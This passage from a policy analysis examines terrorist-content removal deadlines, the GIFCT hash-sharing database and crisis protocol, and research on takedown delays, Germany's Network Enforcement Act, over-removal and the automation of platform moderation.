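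Supporters of the EU's proposed regulation on terrorist content also cited the Christchurch attack as a reason to adopt it quickly. The regulation's one-hour limit predated the attack; the European Commission had proposed it six months earlier, in September 2018. In April 2019, a month after the attack, the European Parliament voted to accept the limit for removal orders but still opposed any general duty to monitor uploads. The final regulation came two years later and kept both the one-hour limit and the rule that authorities cannot require automated tools.

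In Britain, some of these voluntary arrangements are moving closer to law. In 2025 the regulator Ofcom proposed that platforms use hash matching to detect terrorism content, and that those with live video have human moderators available at all times. Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (June 2026) recommends that certain services prepare a plan for sudden surges of illegal content. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, companies may choose other methods, but following Ofcom's codes is a recognised way to meet their binding duties. In June the new crisis measures still had to go through Parliament, and Ofcom expected to decide on its remaining proposals in the autumn.

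| Measure | Legal force | What it asks of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Christchurch Call, 2019 | Voluntary | Prevent uploads and limit the spread of terrorist content |
| Industry crisis protocol, 2019 | Voluntary, for members | Share alerts and fingerprints after an attack |
| Australian Act, 2019 | Binding, with criminal penalties | Remove violent material expeditiously |
| EU regulation, 2021 | Binding | Carry out removal orders within one hour; take extra measures if exposed |
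| UK crisis measures, 2026 | Recommended way to meet binding duties; awaiting Parliament in June | Prepare and apply a crisis plan |

### The industry's shared database

The industry protocol belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. Before the attack, GIFCT ran a shared database of fingerprints, but only for material from organisations on a United Nations sanctions list covering al-Qaeda and Islamic State, so material from a lone far-right gunman did not qualify. In 2019 GIFCT extended the database to attackers who film or broadcast their own violence, and agreed to become an independent organisation.

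GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the database works. When a member company finds a video it considers terrorist content, it makes a fingerprint of the video and, if the video meets the shared criteria, adds the fingerprint to the database with a label. The company does not share the video or any data about the user. If someone uploads the same video to another member's platform, that company's software can detect the match, and the company decides what to do under its own rules.

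At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million fingerprints of roughly 408,000 distinct items (329,000 images and 79,000 videos). One item can have many fingerprints because each near-identical copy adds its own. The Christchurch attack accounted for 90,772 fingerprints, more than any other attack except a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India.

The crisis protocol determines when members can add material from a new attack to the database. Under the rules in force from 2021 to 2025, the highest level required an ongoing attack, a video by the perpetrator or an accomplice, footage of murder or attempted murder, and copies on a member's platform or so widely available that they were bound to reach one. GIFCT's board had to approve the activation. GIFCT then alerted its members and the affected country's government, and opened the database to fingerprints of the footage. The protocol did not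 oblige members to remove anything and set no deadline.

### One platform's mistake on every platform

A shared database can also spread errors. If one company wrongly labels a news report as terrorist propaganda, every other member's software may flag the same report. Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022) notes that all moderation systems make mistakes, but that those mistakes have a greater effect when many sites rely on the same list.

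A case at Meta shows how such an error can persist within a single company. Meta had added a cartoon criticising police violence in Colombia to an internal database of banned images, and its software then removed the cartoon wherever users posted it. CDT (2022), a digital-rights group, told the Oversight Board that Meta should disclose more about how it uses this database. The Board found that 215 users had appealed and that 98% of the appeals had succeeded, yet the cartoon had stayed in the database. When many companies share a database, a user who wins an appeal on one platform could face the same removal on another.

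GIFCT's main reply is that adding a fingerprint does not automatically remove anything from another member's platform. Its diagram shows the second company sending a match to a human reviewer before acting. This would be a good safeguard if all members followed it, but each member decides how to use the database. Sonderby's statement shows that Facebook's software automatically removed matches with the Christchurch video. Companies are also least likely to have a person review each match during a crisis, when matches arrive by the thousand.

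GIFCT can also point to its narrow criteria, which are meant to cover severe material that most members agree on, and to its procedure for correcting errors. Members can comment on a fingerprint, and the company that added it can withdraw it. In the vast majority of comments, members agree with the original label, but only about 2% of the fingerprints had received any feedback by the end of 2025, so the comments are weak evidence about the other 98%.

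Outsiders would find it hard to check the rest. A fingerprint cannot be turned back into the image, which protects users' privacy but means that another company can judge it only by finding a matching upload. Companies delete the originals when their retention periods end but do not have to withdraw the fingerprints, so the database may contain fingerprints of material that nobody can examine any more. GIFCT first reviewed a sample in 2022, and its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* says it would implement outside recommendations on accuracy and transparency throughout 2025.

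### How the system did in later attacks

The protocol's first test came in October 2019, after a shooting at a synagogue in Halle, Germany. The founding companies began exchanging information at about 5 a.m., according to Bromell, but GIFCT learned of the attacker's video only at about 9.15 and activated the protocol at 10.09. The table compares Halle with four later attacks in the United States.

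| Attack | When GIFCT activated the protocol | Distinct items added while it was active |
|---|---|---|
| Halle, October 2019 | About 54 minutes after learning of the video | 36 videos |
| Glendale, May 2020 | 9 p.m. Pacific time on the day | 198 videos |
| Buffalo, May 2022 | About two hours after the attack | About 130 videos and 740 images |
| Memphis, September 2022 | 9.06 p.m. Eastern time on the day | About 49 videos and one image |
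| San Diego, May 2026 | The next day | About 110 items |

All of these video counts are far below the 800 or more variants of the Christchurch footage, which is consistent with better containment. But they measure how many different versions members found, not how many people watched, as GIFCT's *Debrief on Buffalo, New York CIP Activation* (2022) notes about its own figures. A low count can also mean that few people tried to spread a video, or that members missed variants.

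The Buffalo attack is the most informative comparison because the attacker imitated the Christchurch gunman. He broadcast live on Twitch, which cut the stream less than two minutes after the shooting began. At most 28 people had watched it, compared with almost 200 views for the live Christchurch broadcast. Millions of people still saw the footage because someone had recorded it and users of large platforms posted links to copies on smaller sites.

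GIFCT's database could not stop this because it did not yet accept fingerprints of web links and many of the small sites were not members. By 19 May, five days after the attack, Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative, had found 105 unique copies of the video and the attacker's manifesto on 26 platforms. In the Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT’s Effectiveness In Curbing Extremist Content Online In Question*, the computer scientist Hany Farid, an adviser to the project, said that GIFCT had failed even with hindsight from Christchurch.

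Some of the experts Ofcom interviewed were more positive, and credited the database and the protocol with a significant reduction in terrorist material on members' platforms since 2019. Ofcom reached a less favourable conclusion when it compared the Buffalo and Memphis attacks. GIFCT activated the same protocol for both, but the Buffalo footage spread much more widely. Ofcom concluded that the industry's response appeared to have played very little part in the difference, and that promotion by a small group of dedicated supporters mattered more. Two attacks are too few to settle the question, and both views could be right, because the experts were talking about members' platforms and Ofcom about the whole internet.

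GIFCT had grown to 39 members by the end of 2025, including TikTok, Snap and Roblox, which all joined that year. X, formerly Twitter, left in 2025 to focus on its own safety work. In September 2025, GIFCT replaced its protocol with a more flexible version after a review raised concerns about AI-generated content around terrorist attacks. Such content could be a particular problem for hash matching because newly generated footage has no earlier copy to match.

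Members are also using the system more often. From March 2019 to the end of 2025, GIFCT opened the database to perpetrators' footage after 13 attacks. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists ten more between January and 10 November 2026. The new version of the protocol may explain part of the increase, since it no longer separates live or recorded video from other material made by an attacker.

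The San Diego attack in May 2026 exposed a gap that better matching would not close. Two teenagers killed three people at a mosque and cited the Christchurch gunman as a model. According to CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show*, they showed the attack on a video call over Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The company cannot see its users' calls, so it had no video to scan. One viewer pointed a second phone at the call so that someone on Discord, a chat platform, could watch, and that person recorded it. The recording later reached websites that specialise in violent footage and have attracted admirers of mass shooters. These sites have little reason to join a voluntary scheme for removing such footage.

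## What faster removal achieves and how often it removes lawful content

The case for removal deadlines depends on the assumption that illegal posts do less harm if platforms take them down sooner. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested part of that assumption in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*. They measured how long illegal posts had stayed up on five platforms in 2024, then simulated how far such posts spread at different removal speeds.

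### How long illegal posts stay online

The researchers used the EU's public database of moderation decisions, which records when a user posted an item and when the platform acted on it. Platforms' own transparency reports usually measure only the time since the platform received a notice. The sample was about 513,000 decisions in which a platform expressly gave illegality as the reason. The researchers left out X because its entries looked unreliable.

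The curve fitted to each platform gives the share of posts still online after t days as e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average delay before removal. If that delay is six days, 37% of posts are still up after six days and 14% after twelve.

| Platform | Decisions in the sample | Fitted average delay |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
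| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

Truong and colleagues call these estimates optimistic because the curve gives little weight to the posts that stayed up longest. The averages also combine very different kinds of cases. About 92% of YouTube's decisions concerned copyright, with an average delay of 276 days. For hate speech, YouTube's average was 12 days, close to TikTok's 10. For privacy violations, YouTube's average was 2,362 days (more than six years), probably because people often complain for the first time about old videos. TikTok's averages ranged from one day for child endangerment to 54 days for fraud.

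The sample is also a small and unusual part of all moderation, because it includes only posts that a platform removed and chose to label illegal. Platforms justify more than 99% of their decisions by their own rules, even when the content may also be illegal. The sample therefore excludes a terrorist video that software blocks at upload under a company rule. It also excludes illegal posts that are still online. The delays in the sample could be much longer than the delay for a typical illegal post.

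### What a simulation found about speed

The simulation had 10,006 users, connected by part of a real Twitter follower network. At each step, a user could post something new, reshare a post from their feed or do nothing. One new post in 100 was illegal. The simulated platform had a fixed probability of deleting each illegal post at each step, chosen to produce a given average delay. Deletion removed the post from every feed. The researchers ran the simulation 70 times for each delay and compared the results with 70 runs in which the platform removed nothing.

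When the average delay was below nine hours, removal cut illegal content by 95% to 100% on all three measures: its share of users' feeds, the number of times users saw it, and the number of users who saw any of it. With an average delay of one day, the last two measures fell by only about 60%. Beyond about 46 days, removal made almost no difference to the share of illegal content in feeds. At their fitted delays, TikTok and Facebook remove illegal posts soon enough to have some benefit, while Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube act too late to have a significant effect.

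The 60% figure assumes an average delay of one day, so it is not an estimate of what a 24-hour legal limit would achieve. With that average, 37% of illegal posts are still up after 24 hours and 5% after three days, and they keep collecting views. If a platform removed every illegal post within 24 hours of upload, the average delay would be shorter and none would still be up after that.

The exact thresholds depend on several simplifications. The model treats illegal posts as no more appealing than lawful ones. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) found that hateful tweets received 7% to 10% more likes and 4% to 7% more retweets than other tweets, so delay may do more harm than the simulation implies, at least for hate speech. The model also leaves out posts recommended from accounts a user doesn't follow, which are a large part of what people watch on TikTok, and new uploads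 of deleted videos, which thousands of people made after Christchurch. The results held when the researchers changed the network, the amount of illegal content and the share of it that came from a few users. It seems safe to conclude that hours matter more than weeks, but not that nine hours is a critical point on any real platform.

### Most of the delay comes before the notice

A legal deadline limits only the time a platform takes to act after it receives a notice or order. In 2022, platforms reported removing 80% of illegal content within 24 hours in Germany and Austria, and by 2024 most were already reporting a median response of under 24 hours. Truong and colleagues conclude that much of the long delay in their data occurs before anyone detects or reports the post.

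A hateful video that stays on TikTok for the average of ten days is online for 240 hours. In late 2025, TikTok's median response time to hate speech reports was about three hours. If a new law cut that to one hour, the video would be online for 238 hours. The same two hours would matter far more for footage of an attack that somebody reports within minutes, because they could be most of its time online.

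A deadline could still shorten the earlier period indirectly if it led companies to search for illegal posts themselves. The simulation cannot show whether this happens, and neither can the database, which does not record when a platform received a notice or detected the post. The researchers want platforms to add that date, which would let outsiders see how much of each delay a deadline could affect.

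Despite their results, Truong and colleagues do not recommend strict deadlines for every case. They think platforms should immediately remove only obviously illegal posts and take time over the rest, because haste and the threat of fines can both lead to over-removal.

### What happened to hate in Germany

Two groups of economists studied how people responded to Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which a simulation cannot show. Both found modest reductions in hateful language on Twitter.

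Andres and Slivko compared followers of the far-right AfD in Germany with followers of a similar Austrian party, the FPÖ, who lived outside Germany and were not subject to the Act. Their main sample contained about 160,000 tweets on migration and religion, posted by some 1,300 users in the 18 months before and the 18 months after the deadlines began to apply. They scored the tweets with Perspective, Google software that rates how hateful or rude a text is.

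After the Act took effect, the German users' scores fell by about two points out of 100 relative to the Austrian group, or 5% to 6% of the average on the main measures. The number of tweets that strongly attacked people's identity fell by 11%, or about one fewer per user every three months. Neither the scores for threats nor the language of tweets on other subjects changed significantly. One weakness is the comparison group, because the FPÖ joined Austria's government in December 2017, weeks before the German deadlines began, and its followers may have had their own reasons to write differently.

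*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) uses 811,332 tweets containing the German word for "refugee" to compare users within Germany who should have been more affected by the Act with other users there. Among AfD followers, toxicity fell by about 5% of the average. Among the quarter of users whose tweets had been most toxic before the Act, it fell by 19%. That is roughly the difference between demanding that "refugee scum" leave Germany and demanding that "these refugees" leave.

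Some of the larger fall may be a statistical artefact. The researchers selected those users for their unusually toxic earlier tweets, and unusual values tend to move back towards the average on their own. The comparison by party does not have this problem, and its result is close to Austria's, so 5% is probably the safer figure.

The same researchers also tested whether the Act reduced violence. They used records of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents between 2016 and 2019, most of them damage to refugees' homes, and measured each municipality's exposure to online hate by the number of AfD Facebook followers per inhabitant. After the Act, municipalities with exposure one standard deviation higher had 1% fewer incidents than would otherwise be expected. The effect was about twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person. Surveys showed no improvement in attitudes towards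 refugees. The researchers infer that the Act made it harder to organise attacks online.

In a separate test, the researchers built a "synthetic Germany", a weighted mix of 21 other countries whose hate crime rates had followed Germany's before the Act. After the Act, the real Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than the synthetic one. This is a much bigger claim than the municipal result, since a 1% reduction in Germany's roughly 2,500 recorded anti-refugee incidents a year would be about 25. The two estimates cover different crimes, and the municipal method cannot produce a national total. Still, the figure of 250 holds only if nothing else lowered hate crime in Germany relative to those countries. The researchers did check other explanations for the difference between municipalities, including the number of refugees and the end of the refugee crisis, and found them unlikely.

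### Why these gains say little about speed

Both studies measure the effect of the whole Act, including its complaint forms, reporting duties and fines, so they cannot show whether a 24-hour limit worked better than a one-week limit would have.

Faster deletion may not have been the main cause of the milder language. Andres and Slivko found that each user's typical tweet became milder, but they found weaker evidence of change in each user's most hateful tweets. If deletions had caused the shift, the most hateful tweets should have changed most. Complaints and deletions under the Act also did not grow in 2018, when the language was already becoming milder. Andres and Slivko conclude that users were censoring themselves. They also cite a 2020 experiment in which Twitter deleted only 3.5% of the hateful tweets the experimenter reported and 2.1% of the unreported ones. But users in that experiment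 showed no sign of becoming more cautious after losing a tweet, which is some evidence against self-censorship, at least as a response to having one's own tweets deleted.

Self-censorship makes errors harder to assess because removal statistics don't include posts that people decided not to write. The software measured how hateful or rude a tweet sounded, not whether it was illegal. Some of the improvement probably came from people expressing lawful opinions more politely, and some may have come from people not expressing them at all. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no increase in talk of censorship, and they estimate that the Act raised the number of people using the affected platforms by 8.1%. They suggest that hate speech may have been keeping some people away. But they say a full assessment would have to include harm to free speech, which is harder to measure.

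In interviews for *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate*, civil society organisations that work against online hate said the Act had done little to reduce the prevalence or visibility of hate speech. The paper attributes this to the Act's reliance on users' complaints, and to recommendation algorithms and other features that the Act did not regulate. The interviews are compatible with the economic studies, since few people reading Twitter would notice a 5% fall in average toxicity.

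### The comments that vanished

The most widely quoted evidence of over-removal comes from The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024). The group monitored 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels run by media outlets, politicians and parties, 20 each in France, Germany and Sweden, for two weeks per country in June and July 2023. Its software recorded the comments every eight to ten minutes. Of 1,276,731 comments, 43,497 disappeared. Legal experts then read random samples of these and judged whether each one broke national law.

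| Pages or channels | Comments that vanished | Vanished comments that were lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% |

On average, more than 56% of the deleted comments were ordinary opinions that attacked nobody, such as a Swedish woman's complaint about having to give birth without anaesthesia. Their removal is concerning regardless of who deleted them. The group suggested that Germany's very high figures could reflect the Network Enforcement Act and its fines.

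The data cannot support that suggestion, mainly because nobody knows who deleted the comments. An author may delete a comment to correct a typing error, and a politician's staff may delete criticism. *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden* (Mchangama, 2024) acknowledges this. Mchangama, who directs the group, points to Meta's report that it found nearly 95% of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it. But that is a share of the content Meta acted on, so it does not show how many of the deleted comments Meta removed. It also fits poorly with the Act as an explanation, because the German deadlines applied only to content that somebody had complained about.

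Platforms' rules also ban a great deal of lawful speech, such as spam. The experts applied only the laws on expression, so the comments they classed as lawful included an offer of €850,000 to a "trustworthy person". The offer looks like attempted fraud, and few people would object to its deletion.

The comparison between countries does not isolate the Act's effect either. Lawful comments that disappeared made up about 0.6% of all comments on the German Facebook pages but 1.1% on the French pages, although France had no comparable deadline in force. On YouTube the German figure was the highest, as expected if the Act caused over-removal. The French pages were also monitored during riots over a police killing, and French law forbids more kinds of defamation, so a lower lawful share in France need not reflect more careful moderation.

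The Future of Free Speech also concluded that over-removal may be a bigger problem than the failure to remove illegal content. But the experts read only comments that had disappeared, so they could not count the illegal ones that stayed up.

Others who cite the study tend to leave out these limits. ITIF's *Germany's Content Moderation Regulation*, a briefing from an American technology-policy think tank, argues that the 24-hour rule encourages over-removal and cites "studies showing" that 87.5% to 99.7% of removed content was lawful. The lower number comes from French YouTube channels, which the German rule did not govern. In the magazine Reason, Tuccille (2024) wrote that critics of European speech laws "now have receipts". The study shows that many lawful comments disappear from large pages, but it does not measure the effect of any deadline.

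### Checking one platform against the law

A better test would examine posts that stayed up as well as those that came down, and would record who removed them and why. Wagner, Kettemann and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Mapping interpretations of the law in online content moderation in Germany*. An unnamed, medium-sized German platform gave them nearly 2.9 million posts from the first four months of 2019. They drew one random sample of 800 from all posts on the platform and another 800 from those its moderators had deleted.

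Two advanced law students assessed the legality of every post without knowing what the platform had decided or that one sample consisted entirely of deleted posts. They agreed on 92.5% of the posts in the deleted sample and 97% in the general one. Three senior colleagues helped settle disagreements.

In the general sample, the platform had deleted 83 of the 800 posts (10.4%), three for legal reasons and 80 for breaking its terms of service. This helps interpret the figures from Facebook and YouTube, because if moderators make 96% of their deletions under the terms of service, most deleted posts will probably be lawful even if the moderators never make a mistake. An earlier survey of more than 100 news sites, cited by Wagner and colleagues, found that moderators deleted 10% to 11% of users' posts on average, so the 11.46% on German YouTube channels is not obviously excessive.

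When the platform did apply the law, its interpretation often differed from the researchers'. They believe it removed lawful posts that it mistook for illegal ones and left up other posts that were illegal. They admit that their reading of the law is partly subjective, and their samples are too small for precise error rates. Still, this combination of errors is hard to explain if platforms simply delete whatever looks risky, whereas misunderstanding the law can produce both.

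The students' recorded times ranged from five seconds to 53 minutes for decisions that required only the post itself. Under a one-hour deadline, a moderator could finish the slowest of these decisions only if the post reached them within seven minutes. Many other decisions required reading the surrounding conversation. Some of Facebook's contractors reportedly had about 30 seconds per item, and the researchers consider a meaningful legal assessment generally impossible at that speed. They recommend giving moderators legal training and enough time to make informed decisions.

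### What appeals can reveal about errors

Appeals cover many more decisions than legal reviews, but their results are harder to interpret. The 30% reversal rate for internal appeals under the Digital Services Act is weak evidence of how often platforms are wrong, as two hypothetical examples show.

A platform that reports reversing 30% of appealed removals could have made mistakes in 10% or 40% of all its removals, even if it decides every appeal correctly. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. If 40 of the wronged users and 93 of the other 900 appeal, it reverses 40 of 133 decisions, or 30%. If 400 of the removals were mistakes but few wronged users know how to appeal, there might again be 40 appeals from wronged users and 93 from the other 600, which gives the same reversal rate.

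A lack of appeals, as in the Dutch evaluation of removal orders, is even less informative. To measure errors properly, a platform or regulator would have to have qualified people re-judge a random sample of removals, including those nobody appealed. It would also have to report automated and human decisions separately, because a combined average can hide a system that performs badly on one type of content.

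There is evidence that automated systems can perform badly. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) opens with a "jarring statistic" about errors by Meta's software for detecting terrorist content, taken from documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. Mistakes also increased in 2020, when a shortage of reviewers left more decisions to software. Both examples involve older systems. Current models are much better at interpreting text and images, but they can still make a wrong decision when the post doesn't contain the information needed to judge it.

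### Who bears the errors

Like mistaken removal orders, wrongful removals in general probably affect Arabic speakers and Muslims more than other users. The risk is also higher for speakers of small languages and for people who share footage of atrocities as news or evidence.

Some of these people also suffer most when a platform removes too little. A Syrian refugee in Germany may have an Arabic post about the war removed by mistake and also receive threats that the platform leaves up. If the platform removed posts more readily, it would take down more threats but also more lawful posts. Having more reviewers who understand Arabic, or giving reviewers more time for difficult posts, could reduce both kinds of error.

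Some users are also better able than others to get an error corrected. A newspaper whose video disappears can call a contact at the company or hire a lawyer, while an ordinary user may not understand the notification or may be afraid to challenge an accusation of supporting terrorism. Appeal statistics will therefore undercount errors among the groups that experience them more often.

### Limiting a post's reach until a person has reviewed it

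Truong and colleagues propose that platforms could show a post to fewer people while it is being properly assessed, for example by ranking it lower in feeds. This would let platforms act quickly without rushing the final decision. They did not simulate this measure, but its basic drawbacks are easy to calculate.

Suppose users report 100 posts, 20 of them illegal. Each post gets 1,000 views an hour, and a reviewer reaches it after 24 hours.

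| What the platform does before the review | Views of illegal posts | Views that lawful posts lose |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the posts as they are | 480,000 | 0 |
| Cuts their visibility by 90% | 48,000 | 1,728,000 |
| Hides them completely | 0 | 1,920,000 |

Reducing the visibility of posts prevents most views of the illegal ones, but lawful posts lose nearly as much of their audience as they would under a complete block. Under either measure, lawful posts lose four views for each illegal view prevented, because four lawful posts are restricted for every illegal one. A platform can improve that ratio only by choosing more carefully which posts to restrict. Faster review would reduce the number of lawful views lost but leave the ratio the same.

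Reduced visibility is mainly an improvement over permanent removal, which keeps a lawful post down unless its author wins an appeal. Unlike a temporary block, it also lets anyone who already has the link open the post. This helps a journalist's readers and investigators looking for evidence, but it also helps people who deliberately spread attack videos by link, as they did after the Buffalo shooting. Footage of a killing therefore probably needs a complete block.

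If every complaint automatically reduced a post's visibility, a group of users could suppress an opponent's posts by reporting them, at least until a reviewer checked them. In the first half of 2018, Twitter left up about 236,000 items that users had reported under the German Act. An automatic rule would have restricted all of them for some time. A platform could instead restrict a post only when a classifier also gives it a high score, or when the notice comes from an organisation with a record of accurate reports. Truong and colleagues favour closer cooperation with such organisations, and would have them concentrate on the most urgent cases.

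Users may also fail to notice that a platform is showing their post to fewer people, whereas they can see that a post has been removed. An author whose post gets 100 views instead of 1,000 may assume that few people were interested. Without a notification, the author cannot object, and the platform has less reason to finish the review.

In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) warn that deleting posts may distort online debate. As another alternative to removal, they propose using language models to soften hateful wording while keeping the rest of the post. This might work for an insult in an otherwise ordinary political argument, but not for a call to burn down a refugee shelter, where the message itself is illegal. Many users would also object more to a platform rewriting their words than to losing the post.

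Reducing a post's visibility does not satisfy the existing deadlines, so a law would have to expressly allow it. The law could give platforms a few hours after a credible notice to limit the post's spread, then several days for a person to decide whether the post is illegal. The first deadline would apply to a step that software can take and reverse, but the second would need its own penalties.

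## How much of the automation the deadlines caused

If removal deadlines drove platforms to automate moderation, automation should have grown after governments introduced the deadlines, grown more where they applied than elsewhere, and at least slowed where governments repealed them. The evidence fits this account for some content and in one or two places, but not for most of the moderation software that large platforms now use.

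Software can find a post and leave the decision to a person, or it can also remove the post itself. Most of the older figures measure only detection, but critics of deadlines worry mainly about software deciding what to remove.

### What software found before the deadlines applied

Facebook was using software against terrorist propaganda before any binding deadline applied. Bickert and Fishman (2017) gave the company's first public account of this work that June, in *Hard Questions*. In a November update, they reported that of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content Facebook removed, it had found 99% before any user flagged it. Once the company knew about an item, it removed 83% of later copies within an hour of upload. The German deadlines began to apply about five weeks after the update, and the European Commission proposed its one-hour limit in September 2018.

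The 99% figure covers only two groups and only the content that Facebook removed, so it leaves out whatever the company missed. Facebook acknowledged in April 2018 that the figure also "includes detection by our internal reviewers", in a passage quoted in a critic's press release, *For 18 Months, Company has been Repeating Incorrect Statistic to the Public*. But Bickert and Fishman attributed most of the detection to automated matching and text-based machine learning.

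Political pressure came before the deadlines. The companies launched their shared fingerprint database at an EU forum in December 2016. Facebook published the 99% figure as it prepared to meet European authorities about extremist content, according to a Reuters report in Fortune's *Facebook Claims Big Progress in Removing Pro-Terrorist Content* (2017). A company that expects a strict law may build tools to comply with it, or to persuade politicians not to pass it. The deadlines came too late to be the origin of this software, but the threat of them could have led companies to build it.

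For hate speech, the timing fits the deadline account better. In the first quarter of 2018, the first in which the German limits applied, Facebook removed 2.5 million pieces of hate speech worldwide. Its software had flagged just 38% of them, according to *Facebook Removed 2.5 Million Pieces of Hate Speech in the First Quarter* (Reisinger, 2018). The company, now called Meta, later said it found nearly 95% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. Most of the growth thus came after the German Act took effect.

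That growth could also reflect better technology. Fox Business' *Facebook's Training A.I. to Spot ISIS, al Qaeda Posts* reported that Facebook executives acknowledged that extending their success with two terrorist groups to hate speech would be the hard part. The company did not need software on this scale to clear its German queue, which averaged fewer than ten items a day. The earlier trend is unknown because Facebook's first enforcement report (2018) begins in October 2017, only three months before the deadlines applied.

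### Places with and without a deadline

Platforms publish most of their figures for the whole world, which makes it hard to compare countries. The worldwide growth in automation is some evidence that the deadlines were not the main cause, since the United States had no comparable deadline until 2026. In August 2020, Facebook attributed a recent rise in hate speech removals to expanded software in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and to improvements in English. It did not mention German, although it may have improved its German software earlier, possibly because of the Act.

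Indonesia is the clearest case of a law producing automation. Its MR5 regulation took effect in November 2020 and carries heavy fines and the threat of blocking. EFF, an American digital-rights group, describes it as a harsher variant of the German Act. In October 2023 the communications ministry told Meta to delete gambling content within 24 hours or face referral to law enforcement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim ruling in the investigation into Meta*.

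The next year, Meta's worldwide count of items restricted under local law reached 148 million in six months, nearly all of them in Indonesia. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) and later editions show that the count then fell.

| Period | Items Meta restricted under local law, worldwide |
|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 148 million |
| July to December 2024 | 84.6 million |
| January to June 2025 | 35 million |
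| July to December 2025 | 27 million |

A duty to search explains these numbers better than the 24-hour limit does. Meta's page on restrictions in the country, *Indonesia*, says local law obliged the company to restrict gambling content proactively and at scale. In the second half of 2025, only about 24,000 of the more than 27 million restrictions followed reports from the ministry. That is about 130 reports a day, which one person could review in an eight-hour shift at three minutes each. Without the duty to search, Meta could have met a 24-hour limit for those reports with very few reviewers.

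Meta's software blocked millions of posts, but the Indonesian government was still dissatisfied with the company's response to official notices. *Govt confronts Meta over compliance* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that officials made an unannounced visit to Meta's Jakarta office in March 2026 and put its compliance with official notifications at 28.47%. The government's complaint also covered slander and disinformation, which are much harder for software to identify than gambling advertisements.

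### After Germany's fixed times ended

The Digital Services Act replaced the German limits with a duty to decide on notices in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". It also kept the older duty to act expeditiously on known illegal content. If platforms had kept automation only because of the 24-hour and seven-day limits, they could have started returning decisions to people in 2024.

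The Act lets software remove a post without human review but places duties on the platform. A platform that uses automated means to handle a notice must tell the sender. It must also tell the affected user whether it used software in the decision, and include indicators of the software's accuracy and possible error rate in its public reports. If the user complains, the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

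The law guarantees human involvement only after a removal and only for users who complain. Even then, the word "supervision" allows software to recommend an outcome and an employee to approve it after a quick look.

Platforms have had to submit their reasons for each moderation decision to the DSA Transparency Database, a public register, since 25 September 2023. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) explains that each entry records whether automated means found the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. An overall automated share would be a poor measure of automation on social media, because a few online marketplaces dominate the totals. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to an independent compilation of the *DSA Transparency Database*.

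Figures for single platforms are more useful, and TikTok's show no return to human decisions. In the first half of 2026, the company still made about 94% of its EU removals without human review, with far fewer moderators than two years earlier. It also uses automation where no removal deadline applies. In the year to March 2026, it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated, roughly 70% of them automatically (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

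Comparisons between platforms are less reliable. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an early audit of eight social media companies, found many inconsistencies between the database and the companies' own reports on automation. Some figures matched only if fully and partly automated decisions were counted together. Since early 2026, companies have had to use a standard reporting template whose content categories match those in the database, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The template makes mismatches easier to find, but companies still classify their own decisions.

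The repeal is also an imperfect test of the deadlines' effect. The database opened after the new law had begun to apply to the largest platforms, so it has no data from when only the old rules applied. The EU's one-hour limit for terrorist content stayed in force, and the Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of global turnover. A company that has already paid for a classifier has little reason to switch it off when one law is repealed. The evidence since 2024 suggests that automation no longer depends on the German deadlines, but they could still have helped cause it.

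### When the reviewers went home

In March 2020, the large platforms sent most of their reviewers home because of the pandemic. The removal deadlines did not change, so the following months show how a shortage of reviewers alone can affect automation.

YouTube later said it could either limit enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle or let software remove more videos and accept more mistakes. It chose to rely on software, and the effect is visible in its enforcement reports.

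| YouTube worldwide | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after an appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | About 50% |

Removals nearly doubled and reinstatements almost quadrupled. Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both periods, so a greater willingness to appeal does not explain the increase in reinstatements. YouTube had assigned extra staff to appeals, which may explain part of it, but the most likely explanation is that the software removed more videos that were acceptable.

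Facebook's results varied by subject. Between the same two quarters, the hate speech it acted on rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million items, and the share it found before users reported it rose from 89% to 95%. Action on suicide and self-injury content fell from 1.7 million items to 911,000, because the company relied heavily on people to review it. Facebook could not always offer appeals during this period, so its appeal and reinstatement figures cannot show how many more mistakes it made.

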